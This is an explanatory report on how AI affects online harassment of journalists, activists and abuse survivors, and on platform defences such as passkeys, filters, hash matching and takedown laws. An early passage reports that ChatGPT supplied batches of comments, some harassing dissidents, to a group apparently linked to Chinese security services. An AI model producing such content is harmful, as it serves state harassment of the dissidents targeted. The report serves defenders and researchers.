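ChatGPT did refuse to help with one plan. In mid-October 2025 the user asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who later became prime minister, after she had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan involved negative comments, fake emails from foreign residents and accusations of far-right sympathies. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The operators had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, either by using another model or by writing the material themselves.

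OpenAI found the campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but few people had seen the posts. No video had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably doesn't explain the low view counts, since the operators had little success elsewhere either. One status report recorded more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received more than 300 shares or comments.

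The dissidents may have been harmed despite the low engagement. The user's status reports said that some had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. The user may have exaggerated to impress superiors, though, and OpenAI could verify only what had left public traces. The accounts of Hui Bo and of Li Ying, a dissident known as "Teacher Li", were still active at the end of November 2025.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a follow-up published in June, describes another group of accounts, probably run by a private Chinese firm that worked for provincial governments. The group asked ChatGPT for short comments insulting Li, but the model refused to write personal attacks. A second group, probably connected with the Chinese security services, obtained large batches of comments from ChatGPT, some of which harassed dissidents. Most of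 the posts OpenAI found from these groups received little or no response.

Hui Bo and Jie Lijian could not know the answer to a survey question about whether AI played a part in the attacks on them. They saw hostile replies, impostors and a false obituary, which people have long been able to produce without AI.

### Partner abuse

Data are most limited for people abused by their partners. RSF and Free Press Unlimited count only journalists. The UN Women survey recruited women through their professions, and its main question about online violence concerned violence at work. It found that 12% had had personal images shared without their consent, and current or former partners may have shared some of them. The two papers don't identify the people responsible, although Posetti and colleagues planned to analyse perpetrators in a later report.

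Studies of nudification provide only indirect evidence. Some of the 4chan fakes that Cui and colleagues collected may show the requesters' former partners, and others classmates or colleagues. The New York studies of survivors describe the behaviour of abusive partners in detail, but they predate today's image generators.

Private abuse is also hard to count. A press-freedom monitor can find a video that thousands of people have shared, but an abuser may send a fake picture only to his victim's parents, or show it only to her as a threat. If he uses AI to find her new address, she may never learn how he got it. She may also be unsure whether a nude picture is fake or one he took secretly while they lived together.

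If AI has increased harassment, it is more likely to have done so through fake images, impersonation and large numbers of messages than through surveillance. The technology clinics could check this with little extra work by adding a question about fake pictures, voices and messages to their questionnaire. They could then at least count cases, though only among survivors who reach a clinic.

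## How do the threat models of these groups change?

A threat model for a reporter, an activist or an abuse survivor can start with the barriers that used to stop an attacker and whether AI has lowered each one. It doesn't need counts of known cases, which are too patchy to show what to prepare for.

| Attacker | Old barrier | What AI does to the barrier | What still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers who want to silence a journalist | Hours of work for each attack, and the skill to make a convincing fake | One person can produce what used to take a group, and can copy a voice from a broadcast | Strangers still need an audience, and colleagues can check a suspicious call by ringing back |
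| A state that wants to identify or silence activists | Investigators' time, and a poor command of the target's language | A program can look for the person behind a pseudonym for a few dollars, and phishing messages contain fewer mistakes | Logins that don't work on fake websites, and trust between people who have met |
| A partner or former partner who wants control | The need for a real intimate picture, or for real words to use against the victim | An ordinary photograph is enough, and he can invent messages and recordings | AI doesn't give him her phone or passwords, so new devices and a safety plan matter as much as before |

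### Journalists, their readers and their sources

A campaign against a journalist used to need a crowd, or an organisation that could pay for one. In workshops run by Kelley and colleagues, harassment experts said that a lone attacker can now do similar work, and that amateurs learn the methods of well-funded groups by swapping tips. A local reporter therefore has to consider opponents she could once have ignored, such as an angry landlord working alone over a weekend.

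Attackers can also use a journalist's credibility against other people. In Sweden, a fake advertisement showed the financial journalist Gabriel Mellqvist endorsing an investment platform, and about 500 investors lost roughly 46 million euros, according to Free Press Unlimited. The International Press Institute (IPI) recorded the case of Panchenko, a producer at the Ukrainian outlet Ukraïner, who found videos that used a copy of her voice to make hateful remarks about Polish people. She told her followers that the voice wasn't hers, and said the videos had damaged her reputation and could put her in danger.

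A journalist who is impersonated may be among the last to know. Maldita.es' *‘I found out I’d been impersonated months later’* (2026) describes how Euronews reporter Jorge Liboreiro learned from colleagues that a disinformation campaign had used his name to spread a false story about a Hungarian politician. This kind of impersonation doesn't require AI.

When someone impersonates a journalist, sources have more to lose than readers. *Tall Tales*, an investigation by Citizen Lab, a digital rights group at the University of Toronto, describes hackers who posed as staff of ICIJ, the network behind the Panama Papers. Citizen Lab concluded with high confidence that the hackers worked at the Chinese government's request. The hackers invited a Uyghur rights group and a Taiwanese media organisation to give interviews, then sent links to "interview questions" that led to password-stealing pages. When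 the Taiwanese recipient didn't respond, they sent a copy of an ICIJ author page as proof of identity.

These hackers used text and copied web pages. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, reports that ordinary computers can now clone a voice in real time. A fake reporter could therefore also speak to a source. In 2024, fraudsters used AI-generated participants in a video conference to obtain $25 million in transfers from the engineering firm Arup. Sources now have as much reason to check that a reporter is genuine as reporters have always had to check sources.

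### Activists

Lermen and colleagues conclude that pseudonyms no longer provide "practical obscurity", the protection that came from how much work it took to identify someone. AI mainly reduces that work, so a government that was already willing to spend weeks on an opposition leader gains fairly little. The threat grows more for people around the leader, such as a student who once designed a protest poster and whom an investigator would not have spent a week identifying.

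In two smaller tests on Reddit users who had written about academic life or their careers, the agent identified 25% to 52% of the users, and 72% to 90% of the names it gave were correct. A government that tolerates mistakes could act on all of those names, including the wrong ones.

Citizen Lab also argues that hired hackers are cheap enough for a state to target whole diaspora communities. Documents leaked from the Chinese contractor I-Soon list access to a Vietnamese traffic police website at $15,000. One group that Citizen Lab tracked used more than a hundred web domains over nine months and approached some people who had only loose ties to the movements it was watching.

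Mehmet Tohti, a Uyghur-Canadian activist, was one of its targets. In April 2025 he received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from a well-known Uyghur film director, who asked for his email address. An email then invited him to preview a documentary. Tohti confirmed that the film company named in the link existed, then clicked. The page asked for his Google login, so he closed it. He contacted Citizen Lab after a later email imitated a Google security alert in Traditional Chinese, which he doesn't read.

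Language mistakes like this one have protected many activists. Officials and researchers in Taiwan told Daepp and colleagues that errors in converting mainland China's simplified characters to Taiwan's traditional ones had long helped them recognise foreign influence campaigns, and that AI helps attackers avoid them. An attacker still has to choose the right language, which Tohti's attacker did not do.

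The improvement also varies by language. In March 2026 someone impersonated a politician from Armenia's Civil Contract party in emails to people working on fair elections. CyberHUB-AM, an Armenian security group, suspected AI or translation software because the Armenian was substandard (*Alert*, 2026). It also called the Armenian "professional", so the mistakes can't have been very obvious. Daepp and colleagues likewise found that AI was still weak in many of India's smaller languages. Activists who work in English or Spanish can already expect fluent phishing, while those who work in a language with few speakers may have somewhat longer before they face it.

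### Survivors of partner abuse

Someone who wanted to publish sexual pictures of a former partner used to need real ones or considerable skill with editing software. *Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) compares the evidence such abuse leaves with and without AI. In one invented example, Mallory secretly films sex with Alice and uploads the video after Alice ends the relationship. The video shows the flat they shared and Mallory's tattoos, and the file contains further identifying data.

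With AI, an abuser, Mallory, can make a nude video of Alice from ordinary pictures of her, and nothing in the video points to Mallory. The police might find nudification software or the original pictures on Mallory's phone, but they would first need another reason to search it. A voyeur can also use AI instead of hiding a camera in a changing room, so he leaves no fingerprints there and doesn't appear on security footage. Wyss and colleagues drew these scenarios from earlier research and reported cases but didn't measure how often police identify either kind of abuser.

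The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review of AI risks, found that abusers increasingly use sexual deepfakes against their partners. An abuser could also forge evidence before a custody hearing, such as a chat or a recording of a threat in a clone of his partner's voice. There is no good count of such forgeries.

A harasser can also claim that genuine evidence is fake, an advantage the legal scholars Chesney and Citron named the "liar's dividend". *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) examines it at the International Criminal Court, where a commander confronted with a video of an unlawful order might say that someone had cloned the audio. Even if the judges don't believe him, the claim may create doubt or leave the other side to prove that the recording is authentic, as *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media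 Detection* (2026) explains. A survivor with a threatening voicemail could need an expert she can't afford to authenticate it.

That paper also mentions that Scottish criminal law requires evidence from at least two independent sources to prove a crucial fact. Survivors elsewhere could benefit from meeting the same standard. A voicemail is harder to dismiss if the phone company's records show the call and a friend heard the message that evening.

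Abuse survivors have to add fake pictures and recordings to their threat models, while the dangers that come from closeness remain. *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) calls these older dangers "intimate threats". For example, an abuser who knows a survivor's PIN doesn't need to clone anyone's voice.

### Advice that has lost force

Some common safety advice worked because a particular step was hard for the attacker, and it weakens when that step becomes easy.

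The advice "never share intimate photos" still prevents real pictures from leaking, but a woman who has always followed it can now find a fake sexual picture of herself online. Extortionists used to spend time on dating and messaging apps persuading people to send something compromising. Wyss and colleagues note that extortionists can now skip this stage and threaten to publish a fake. Keeping all photos of oneself offline isn't realistic for a television reporter, or for anyone whose relatives post pictures.

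Many official pages, including Liverpool John Moores University's guide to phishing emails, still advise readers to look for spelling mistakes. The University of Sussex's *Urgent* (2026) passed on to staff an alert that warned of AI-powered phishing and contrasted it with older messages full of obvious errors. A clumsy message still deserves suspicion, but it is dangerous to assume that a well-written one is safe.

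A familiar voice is no longer enough reason to trust a caller, because AI can now imitate voices that once only a gifted mimic could. If an editor gets an urgent call from someone who sounds like a reporter in the field, asking for a source's number, the editor should hang up and call the reporter's usual number.

Pseudonyms still hide people's identities from casual readers, but they offer much less protection against anyone looking for a particular person. Small details can identify someone when combined. Earlier research by Sweeney, cited by Lermen and colleagues, found that postcode, date of birth and gender together could single out 87% of Americans. A person who mentions her neighbourhood in one post and her birthday in another has revealed most of this information, and an AI agent can read all of her posts in minutes. Someone who would be in danger if identified should assume that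 a long posting history can identify her.

### Advice that still holds

The advice that still works relies on things AI can't help an attacker with, such as a cryptographic key, an unpublished fact or a secret known to two people.

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website holds one, and the other stays on the user's phone or computer, or in a password manager, where it signs a challenge to prove who is logging in. Each pair belongs to one website, so a fake login page gets nothing it can use, however convincing the email that led there. Physical security keys, small devices that plug into a computer, work the same way. Six-digit codes from an authenticator app are weaker because, as Citizen Lab found, a fake page can pass them on to the real one. CyberHUB-AM recommends either method, but a key is the better choice for activists with a state opponent.

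Attackers can use persuasion to get around a passkey in two ways. The first is to ask the target to let an outside app into her account, as the Armenian emails did. Clicking "allow" would have let the app read and change all her email, and changing her password afterwards wouldn't have removed it. This attempt apparently failed because Google hadn't approved the app. The second is to talk the target into creating a special password for older programs, which skips the second login step. Citizen Lab reported that a fake US State Department employee did this to Keir Giles, an expert on the Russian military, before Google blocked the attack. Both methods depend on a convincing conversation, which AI can help with. Potential targets therefore benefit from refusing any request for access that arrives by email and occasionally checking their list of connected apps.

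Passkeys can make things worse for someone whose attacker has handled her phone. In *A Framework for Abusability Analysis*, Daffalla, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) tested 19 services by acting as both victim and abuser. An abuser who could unlock a phone could add his own fingerprint to it and keep getting into every account, and the owner would get no clear warning. If he had the phone once and knew the PIN, he could also copy a passkey to his own device. On three services, including TikTok, the researchers found no way for the victim to notice or stop this.

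Removing an abuser's passkey is also difficult. For *Maybe there's only one passkey?* (2026), Daffalla, Myers and colleagues asked 31 people to secure an account on Google, PayPal or LinkedIn after an attacker had added one. None fully secured the account without help, although all had a university degree and seven were consultants at a clinic for abuse survivors. Many used Google's Security Checkup, which doesn't cover passkeys, and thought they had finished. A survivor should therefore set up passkeys on a device the abuser has never handled, and check with an adviser for any the abuser has already added.

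Websites also make mistakes when they add support for passkeys. *The State of Passkeys* reports that 53 of 103 sites tested were open to at least one serious attack. Users can't fix these flaws, but a passkey on a flawed site is still usually safer than a password, which a user can be tricked into typing on a fake page.

Separate accounts still limit the damage when one is stolen. A reporter who uses one address for tips from the public and another for her bank won't lose both to the same phishing email. Separate accounts hide who owns them only if their contents also differ.

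Data brokers are companies that compile and sell personal records, including home addresses and phone numbers. Asking them to delete a record is tedious, and the record may return when a broker buys new data. Removal is still worthwhile because an AI agent that has a person's name can find their home address on a broker's page. Removal helps less against a former partner, who may already know the address, but it can keep him from finding a new one.

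A code word works against a cloned voice because the clone copies a person's voice but not her knowledge. Two people should agree on the word face to face and never write it in a chat that someone else might read. Survivors need to be more careful, since an abuser may know a family's old code word or force someone to reveal it. A word chosen after the separation, with someone who has no contact with the abuser, is safer.

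A response plan agreed with colleagues has become more valuable as the volume of abuse has grown, because several people can share work that would overwhelm one. RSF's *Dealing with Deepfakes (2/3)* (2026) sets out such a plan. The journalist publishes a short, factual warning that a fake is circulating, then hands her social media accounts to someone she trusts. That person saves each fake with its web address, date and account name, stores a timestamped copy in a web archive, and reports the fake to the platform. If the fake is a paid advertisement, the payment may help to trace the sender. A freelancer can make the same agreement with a friend, provided they do so before an attack.

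### Faster harassment or new targets?

People who work on online abuse disagree about how much AI changes the threats. Free Press Unlimited describes AI as a catalyst for existing forms of violence against journalists, such as threats and identity fraud. On this view, defenders need more of the defences they already have. Others think AI endangers people who were previously hard to attack, so defences designed for famous people now have to protect everyone.

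Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues held five workshops, each with eight to ten specialists in one field, to discuss their experiences with AI, the changes they expected and how attackers would use it. An expert on extremism said that AI speeds up propaganda without changing "the entire paradigm", while harassment specialists said that attackers were now targeting teachers and school pupils as well as celebrities, because making a fake no longer takes expertise or time. A child-safety expert said that one photograph online is enough to make someone a victim, and that a platform will act faster for Taylor Swift than for an unknown person.

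Predictions about AI's effect also varied by field. Child-safety experts expected AI to overwhelm systems they had built to recognise a limited stock of known pictures. Election experts expected a modest effect. Harassment experts thought AI would further strain defences that had already failed. Google researchers ran the workshops in Google's offices, with only one group for each field, so the results are informed opinion, some of it now more than two years old.

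Daepp and colleagues, some of whom worked at Microsoft, asked people in Taiwan and India what they had seen. Interviewees said that, besides providing fluency in other languages, AI made it easy to turn text into video and to produce many slightly different versions of the same message. An Indian influencer explained that identical posts made fact-checkers suspect a paid campaign, and that ChatGPT varied the wording. People still did the posting because labour was cheap. These accounts support the first view.

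The study's explanation of who makes harmful fakes is more useful for a threat model. Indian influencers and consultants avoided deceptive videos of politicians because they feared prosecution or losing clients. People who make sexual fakes often work anonymously where nobody enforces the law, so neither fear restrains them. Indian fact-checkers also noticed that use of the voice-cloning service ElevenLabs fell when it began charging about a dollar a month. The price was small, but paying it tied users to an identifiable account. If the fact-checkers were right about the cause, the risk of being identified deters some attackers more than cost does. However, the study covers political propaganda, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't focus on the people it targets.

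The two views are partly compatible, because making attacks much easier can by itself create new targets. Exiled dissidents whom a government was already pursuing mainly face faster attacks, but fake sexual images also threaten people who were not targets before. Most would-be attackers had no real sexual picture of the person and lacked the editing skill to fake one, which almost completely prevented this kind of attack and protected people who had no other protection.

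A rise in victims who aren't prominent and have no powerful enemies would be evidence that the threat has changed in kind. Private individuals make up a large share of the people depicted in fakes on 4chan, which is consistent with such a rise, but the choice of website explains part of that share. The UN Women survey can't show whether the rise has happened, because it covered only women who already had a public role. More people can now become targets, but the risk is still far from equal. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that women in visible positions, including journalists and human rights defenders, face higher volumes of sexualised attacks.

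## What do platform safeguards do for someone under attack?

Someone under attack on a social network can block the attackers, filter what they write, lock down her own account or ask the platform to remove posts. The Australian activist Caitlin Roper and her colleagues at Collective Shout tried nearly all of these measures during an attack that began in 2025, and recorded how the platforms responded.

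### The attack on Collective Shout

Collective Shout campaigns against the sexualisation of women and girls. In April 2025 it demanded that the online store Steam drop *No Mercy*, a game that simulates rape and incest, along with hundreds of similar games. It also pressured payment companies, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal. Steam removed hundreds of titles. More than 260,000 people signed a petition accusing the payment companies of interfering with legal entertainment, and Elon Musk, the owner of X, shared a post about it with the comment "Bravo".

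According to Place (2026), a journalist for the Australian non-profit site Community Directors, the group's opponents first presented it as an enemy of free speech and then turned to threats. They published home addresses, attacked the group's financial systems and made fake newspaper headlines that accused the women of molesting children. Melinda Tankard Reist, the group's director, said people shared such fakes by the thousand. The Star's *AI is making death threats way more realistic* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that some of the violent images showed Roper in a blue dress that she owns and had worn in a newspaper photograph a few years earlier.

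In *X is Not Safe for Women*, Roper describes her routine as "Screenshot, report, block." It took at least an hour each morning and continued through the day. If she did this daily for the eight months the abuse lasted, the mornings alone would have taken about 240 hours, or six working weeks. One man returned under a new name every time she blocked him, sometimes with "Guess who!" and a picture he had sent before. She had blocked and reported 22 of his accounts by the time she wrote the article.

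X removed some posts and accounts that harassed Roper and made others less visible. More often it told her that a post broke no rule, including one with a picture that put her face on pornography. X also recommended that she follow one of her harassers. When she posted examples of the threats, X temporarily locked her account for showing gratuitous gore. Roper says people could no longer find her account by searching for it. Neither X nor xAI, the company behind Grok, answered the New York Times' questions.

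Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, can order platforms to remove abuse. For each post, the group had to supply a screenshot, a link to the post, a link to the user's profile, proof that it had complained to the platform, and the platform's answer. The women gave up after 55 complaints, which would have required 275 pieces of evidence. Roper says eSafety mostly replied that the posts weren't serious enough for it to act. A spokesperson told the news agency AAP that eSafety had no power over abuse aimed at groups, according to Michael West Media's *Activists faced ‘hellish fury’ over violent game ban* (2026).

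Police in Western Australia told Roper they could do nothing unless she knew who the attackers were, though she told Delaney that many had used their real names and faces. The federal police opened an investigation, but Roper said in August 2026 that it had made no progress in more than a year.

Two measures gave the women some relief. A friend took over blocking and reporting on Roper's account, much as RSF advises journalists to arrange. The group also closed its contact forms and social media pages, which kept the abuse out but also prevented supporters from reaching the group for weeks. It still counted 42 successful campaigns in 2025. A freelancer without colleagues or established supporters might not have recovered as well.

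The Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI) published a 129-page report on the case in August 2026. OHPI's *Threats of rape, murder and deepfake porn used against women* quotes the report's conclusion that moderation was inadequate and that abusive posts stayed up long enough to look like public opinion. OHPI wrote the report with Collective Shout, so it mainly presents the target's view. But the women's complaints are specific, and screenshots support some of them.

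### Blocking and comment filters

Blocking applies to an account, so it works best against someone who has only one and doesn't care enough to open another. X has also weakened blocking by letting blocked users read the public posts of people who blocked them, though they still can't reply. Roper found that limiting replies to friends and followers didn't help much either, because strangers could quote her post and add abuse.

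When a survivor of partner abuse blocks her abuser, he may notice and escalate, as he might if she changed a password. Muting avoids this because it hides his messages without telling him, but she may then miss a threat she needs to act on or evidence for a protection order. Someone she trusts could read the messages for her.

Filters hide messages according to what they contain. The simplest use a list of words, which attackers can easily get around by altering the spelling, as when Roper's harassers called on others to "grape and merder" her colleagues. Better filters judge the whole comment. Many publishers have used Perspective, a free Google service that estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. The publisher chooses a cut-off, such as 0.8, and hides or reviews anything above it. A lower cut-off catches more abuse, but also more criticism that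 is angry but legitimate. Google has announced that Perspective won't be available after 2026, so tools built on it need a replacement, which may not be free.

Face Forward, a newer service in Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific, offers women and gender-diverse people in public life free, real-time protection from online abuse. Its first report covers more than 11,000 comments on participants' Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube accounts in May 2026. Facebook accounted for 85% of the comments and 91% of the abusive ones, so a comment there was about 1.8 times as likely to be abusive as one on the other three platforms combined. This suggests setting up the Facebook filter first if time is short, though the best order may differ for a reporter whose readers are mostly on TikTok. The figures are a baseline, so they don't show how much the service reduces abuse. They also exclude X, where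 Roper faced the worst abuse.

Filters spare the target from reading abuse, but other people may still see it elsewhere. For example, a filter on Tankard Reist's own page doesn't remove a false headline from a stranger's page.

### Account-hardening modes

Some companies offer stricter security settings for people attackers are likely to target. Google's free Advanced Protection Program requires a passkey or security key at login, blocks most outside apps from reading the user's email and makes account recovery slower. It stops hackers from using connected apps or special passwords to get around a passkey. Apple's Lockdown Mode protects the phone itself by blocking most types of message attachments and turning off some web features that spyware could exploit.

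These modes suit a reporter or activist whom a state may try to hack, though they are somewhat inconvenient. They would have done little for Roper, because her attackers mostly used public posts and old newspaper photographs.

Platform safeguards can be risky for a survivor whose abuser has handled her devices. If he has already added his own key to her account, stricter login rules won't keep him out, and slower recovery may delay her when she tries to take the account back. She should remove his access before turning on these safeguards.

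### How hash matching works

Hash matching compares each new picture's fingerprint, a short string of digits, with the fingerprints of pictures that people have reported.

In a simplified version, the software shrinks a picture to eight squares and measures the brightness of each from 0 (black) to 100 (white). It then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. The reported picture below has an average brightness of 50, and its fingerprint is 11001100. The distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions in which they differ. If the distance is no greater than a chosen threshold, here 2, the software treats the pictures as copies.

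| Picture | Brightness of the eight squares | Fingerprint | Distance | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported fake | 90, 80, 30, 20, 70, 60, 40, 10 | 11001100 | 0 | Yes |
| Same fake, slightly brighter | 95, 85, 35, 25, 75, 65, 45, 15 | 11001100 | 0 | Yes |
| Same fake with a white caption in one corner | 90, 80, 30, 20, 70, 60, 40, 90 | 11001001 | 2 | Yes |
| New fake of the same woman in another pose | 20, 70, 80, 40, 30, 90, 60, 10 | 01100110 | 4 | No |

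Brightening the picture raises every square and the average by the same amount, so the fingerprint stays the same. The caption changes one square but also raises the average to 60, which flips a second digit. The new fake shows the same woman, but the software compares patterns of light and dark, so it doesn't recognise her. A distance of 4 out of 8 is typical of two unrelated pictures.

Raising the threshold to 4 would catch the new fake but also many innocent pictures. Of the 256 possible eight-digit fingerprints, 37 are within a distance of 2 from the reported one and 163 are within 4, so the filter would block nearly two-thirds of all fingerprints. Real systems use longer fingerprints to make chance matches rare. Facebook's PDQ method produces 256 digits and usually treats pictures as copies if they differ in no more than 31. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128.

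A second fake may still match the first if the attacker makes it from the same photograph and keeps the pose and background. He can avoid this by choosing another photograph or asking the tool for a different scene, which costs almost nothing now that image generators are cheap. Blocking every ordinary photograph of a reporter in advance would also stop her newspaper from posting her portrait.

StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses hash matching to help adults whose intimate pictures someone has shared or threatened to share. The person chooses a picture on their own phone or computer, where the software makes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of it. Only the fingerprint leaves the device. Participating companies, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Reddit, check for matches. The service also accepts AI-made pictures. Microsoft, which uses the fingerprints in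 its Bing search engine, said it had acted on 268,899 images by the end of August 2024. That figure counts images, not people, and doesn't measure how many copies Bing missed.

A person needs a copy of a picture to make a fingerprint of it, so StopNCII can't help her if an abusive former partner says he has a fake but won't show it to her. It also can't stop him from emailing the picture to her parents, or make a nudification site cooperate.

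Some companies check only for exact copies, so an attacker can evade the check with a small edit. In a report on terrorist material, eSafety found that Google checked only for exact copies on YouTube, although tools for finding altered versions already existed. Meta counted more than 800 versions of the attacker's video in the first days after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch.

### Looking for a face

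Likeness detection searches for a person's face instead of a particular picture, so it can find a fake that nobody has reported. YouTube introduced it for creators in its partner programme in October 2025. A creator proves her identity with an official document and a short video of her face. YouTube then looks for her face in other people's uploads and lets her ask it to remove those made with AI.

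The tool helps most with fake advertisements and invented statements. But a television presenter's face appears in thousands of genuine clips, so she or a colleague still has to look through the matches. The tool searches only YouTube, while most nudification takes place on small sites whose operators have no interest in finding victims. Activists who work under a pseudonym may not want to give a large company their identity documents and a scan of their face.

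### What happens to reports

When prevention fails, a target has to ask the platform to remove the material. For *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 people whose intimate pictures others had misused, and found the reporting process hostile, opaque and ineffective. Survivors had to collect evidence on the platform where the abuse had happened, describe the abuse on a form that didn't fit it, and accept that platform's decision.

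In 2024, Qiwei and colleagues tested how X handled reports of abusive images by posting 50 AI-made nude pictures of invented people. They reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations. X removed all 25 pictures reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

The pictures were similar, so the difference probably came from the law. An American platform that ignores a proper copyright notice can lose its protection from lawsuits, but in 2024 it faced no comparable federal penalty for ignoring a privacy complaint. The experiment was small and covered one platform, but a result of 25 to 0 is unlikely to be due to chance.

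A target can file a copyright complaint only if she owns the copyright in the original photo. She usually owns it if the photo was a selfie, but the copyright in a press photograph belongs to the photographer or newspaper, who would have to file instead. The notice must also include the complainant's contact details, which the platform may pass on to the person who posted the picture. This makes filing dangerous for a woman hiding from a former partner, though copyright can be a fast remedy for a journalist with a legal department.

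The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to let users report illegal content, appeal if the platform rejects the report, and take the dispute to an outside body. HateAid, a German organisation that supports people who face digital violence, tested these rights on five large platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. Its lawyers chose 301 posts they considered very likely illegal, mainly hate speech, insults, defamation and incitement.

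According to HateAid's *Rights without reach*, platforms removed posts after a simple report in 44% of cases in 2024 and 47% in 2025. After every available appeal, they had removed 57% of the posts in total.

| Platform | Removed in 2024 | Removed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 78% | 44% |
| Instagram | 52% | 40% |
| YouTube | 38% | 28% |
| TikTok | 33% | 46% |
| X | about 74% | about 74% |

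The drop on Facebook followed Meta's decision in January 2025 to loosen its rules on some political and religious content. HateAid found that Meta's platforms left up posts in 2025 that resembled ones they had removed the year before. That shouldn't have happened, because Meta can relax its own rules but not national law.

X's first place is surprising given Roper's experience. However, HateAid reported posts that lawyers had already checked, through the channel that EU law requires, whereas Roper reported from Australia. X also answered 70% of HateAid's reports in less than an hour, which suggests that software made many of the decisions. Software may recognise a banned symbol or a familiar insult but fail to understand a picture of a particular woman hanging from a noose. HateAid didn't test fake nudes, and it says its sample isn't representative, so the 74% doesn't contradict Roper's account.

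The legal channel is also hard to find. On Facebook, a user needs five clicks to report a threat under the company's own rules and at least 15 to report it as illegal. Only the legal report gives her full rights under the DSA. In a survey by another German organisation, das NETTZ, users abandoned 27% of the reports they started through the legal channel. People in shock who are reporting hundreds of posts will probably give up more often.

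### What remains after a takedown

In July 2026, Shultz searched 160 websites and found 138 women, one in 14 of those in the EU's national parliaments, and nine men linked to deepfake pornography. According to Tech Times UK's *Deepfake Porn Targets 138 EU Women Politicians* (2026), 38 politicians had a fake that was live online. Most of the others appeared in leftover search records or on pages that Shultz calls gateways, which combine a politician's portrait and biography with a link to a nudification tool. To check the method, he also searched for 100 invented names, which produced no results except for seven that happened to match real adult performers.

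One of the websites, CFAKE, closed when the authorities seized its domain in June 2026. More than a month later, Google's index still held 47 records that linked a politician's name to the site. Shultz found them with a programming interface that searches chosen websites. Tech Times UK adds that the researchers couldn't find them with an ordinary Google search, so a casual searcher probably wouldn't see them either.

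In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in late September for the 720 members of the European Parliament, this time on 200 websites. They found results for 46 women, about one in six, and four men. Only eight women, about one in 35, had a fake that was still online. Records from CFAKE still came up for ten members nearly four months after it was seized. Records from websites that New York prosecutors had seized in September also came up for ten members.

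The seizures still helped. Prosecutors in Manhattan took over 12 domains, eight of which accounted for the exposure of 19 of the national politicians. This removed material that those 19 people would otherwise have had to find and report one page at a time. Shultz and colleagues propose that search engines should automatically drop every result from a seized domain, which would spare victims another round of requests.

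They also want payment companies, web hosts and app stores to check whom they serve. *Internet Infrastructure Services Empower Deepfake Abuse, New Study Finds* (Cole, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, Google and Proton were among the main infrastructure providers for sites dedicated to deepfake abuse. After the first study, 119 members of the European Parliament pressed for stricter rules, according to *Mindestens 147 Abgeordnete wurden Ziel sexualisierter Deepfakes* (Rochel, 2026).

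In Shultz's data, exposure was no lower in countries with a specific law against deepfakes. This is weak evidence that such laws fail, because some are very new, a country may pass one because the problem is already bad there, and a website in another country can show the same picture to everyone. But it suggests that a woman can't assume her country's law has made her safer.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

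Unlike the EU, the United States now sets a fixed deadline for removing a fake nude. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to knowingly publish a real or AI-made intimate image of someone without consent. The criminal ban took effect immediately, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Platforms had another year to prepare for the Act's removal rule.

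Since 19 May 2026, a person can send a platform a signed request that identifies the picture, states that she didn't consent to its publication and gives her contact details. The platform must remove the picture within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies, as the National Law Review explains. The rule covers websites and apps that mainly carry what users post, and services that regularly publish such images. It doesn't cover email, so it doesn't apply when an abuser emails a fake to his victim's employer.

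The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule and runs a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make them. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the FTC wrote to 12 nudification sites in May. The FTC's template letter says staff have reason to believe the site falls under the Act and hasn't complied.

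A removal form on a nudification site is of limited use. The site gives the picture to the customer, who shares it somewhere else, and the woman in it may never learn which site he used. The rule helps more on the social networks and forums where the picture ends up.

Warning letters don't show how quickly platforms respond to victims. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained what to do if 48 hours passed without an answer, so the agency evidently expected some platforms to miss the deadline. In November, YAC News' *GOP Trump loyalists stall House bill on AI-generated rape media* (2026) described survivors who had spent months trying to get content removed. YAC News is openly hostile to the Republican leadership, and a few people's experiences can't establish a compliance rate. A useful measure would be the share of valid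 requests that each platform meets within 48 hours. Researchers could also repeat the 2024 experiment on X, since the law has changed the penalty that seemed to explain the experiment's result.

The Senate has passed a second bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people depicted in sexual fakes sue those responsible. House leaders had not scheduled a vote on it by late November. *Misogyny by Design* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Britain is also introducing a 48-hour duty, and that its regulator, Ofcom, began consulting on the details on 25 November.

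### False complaints

A fast removal rule also gives attackers a new way to silence someone. Before Congress passed the Take It Down Act, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people would use it to get lawful posts removed. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of intimate-image abuse, also thought the removal rule could be misused.

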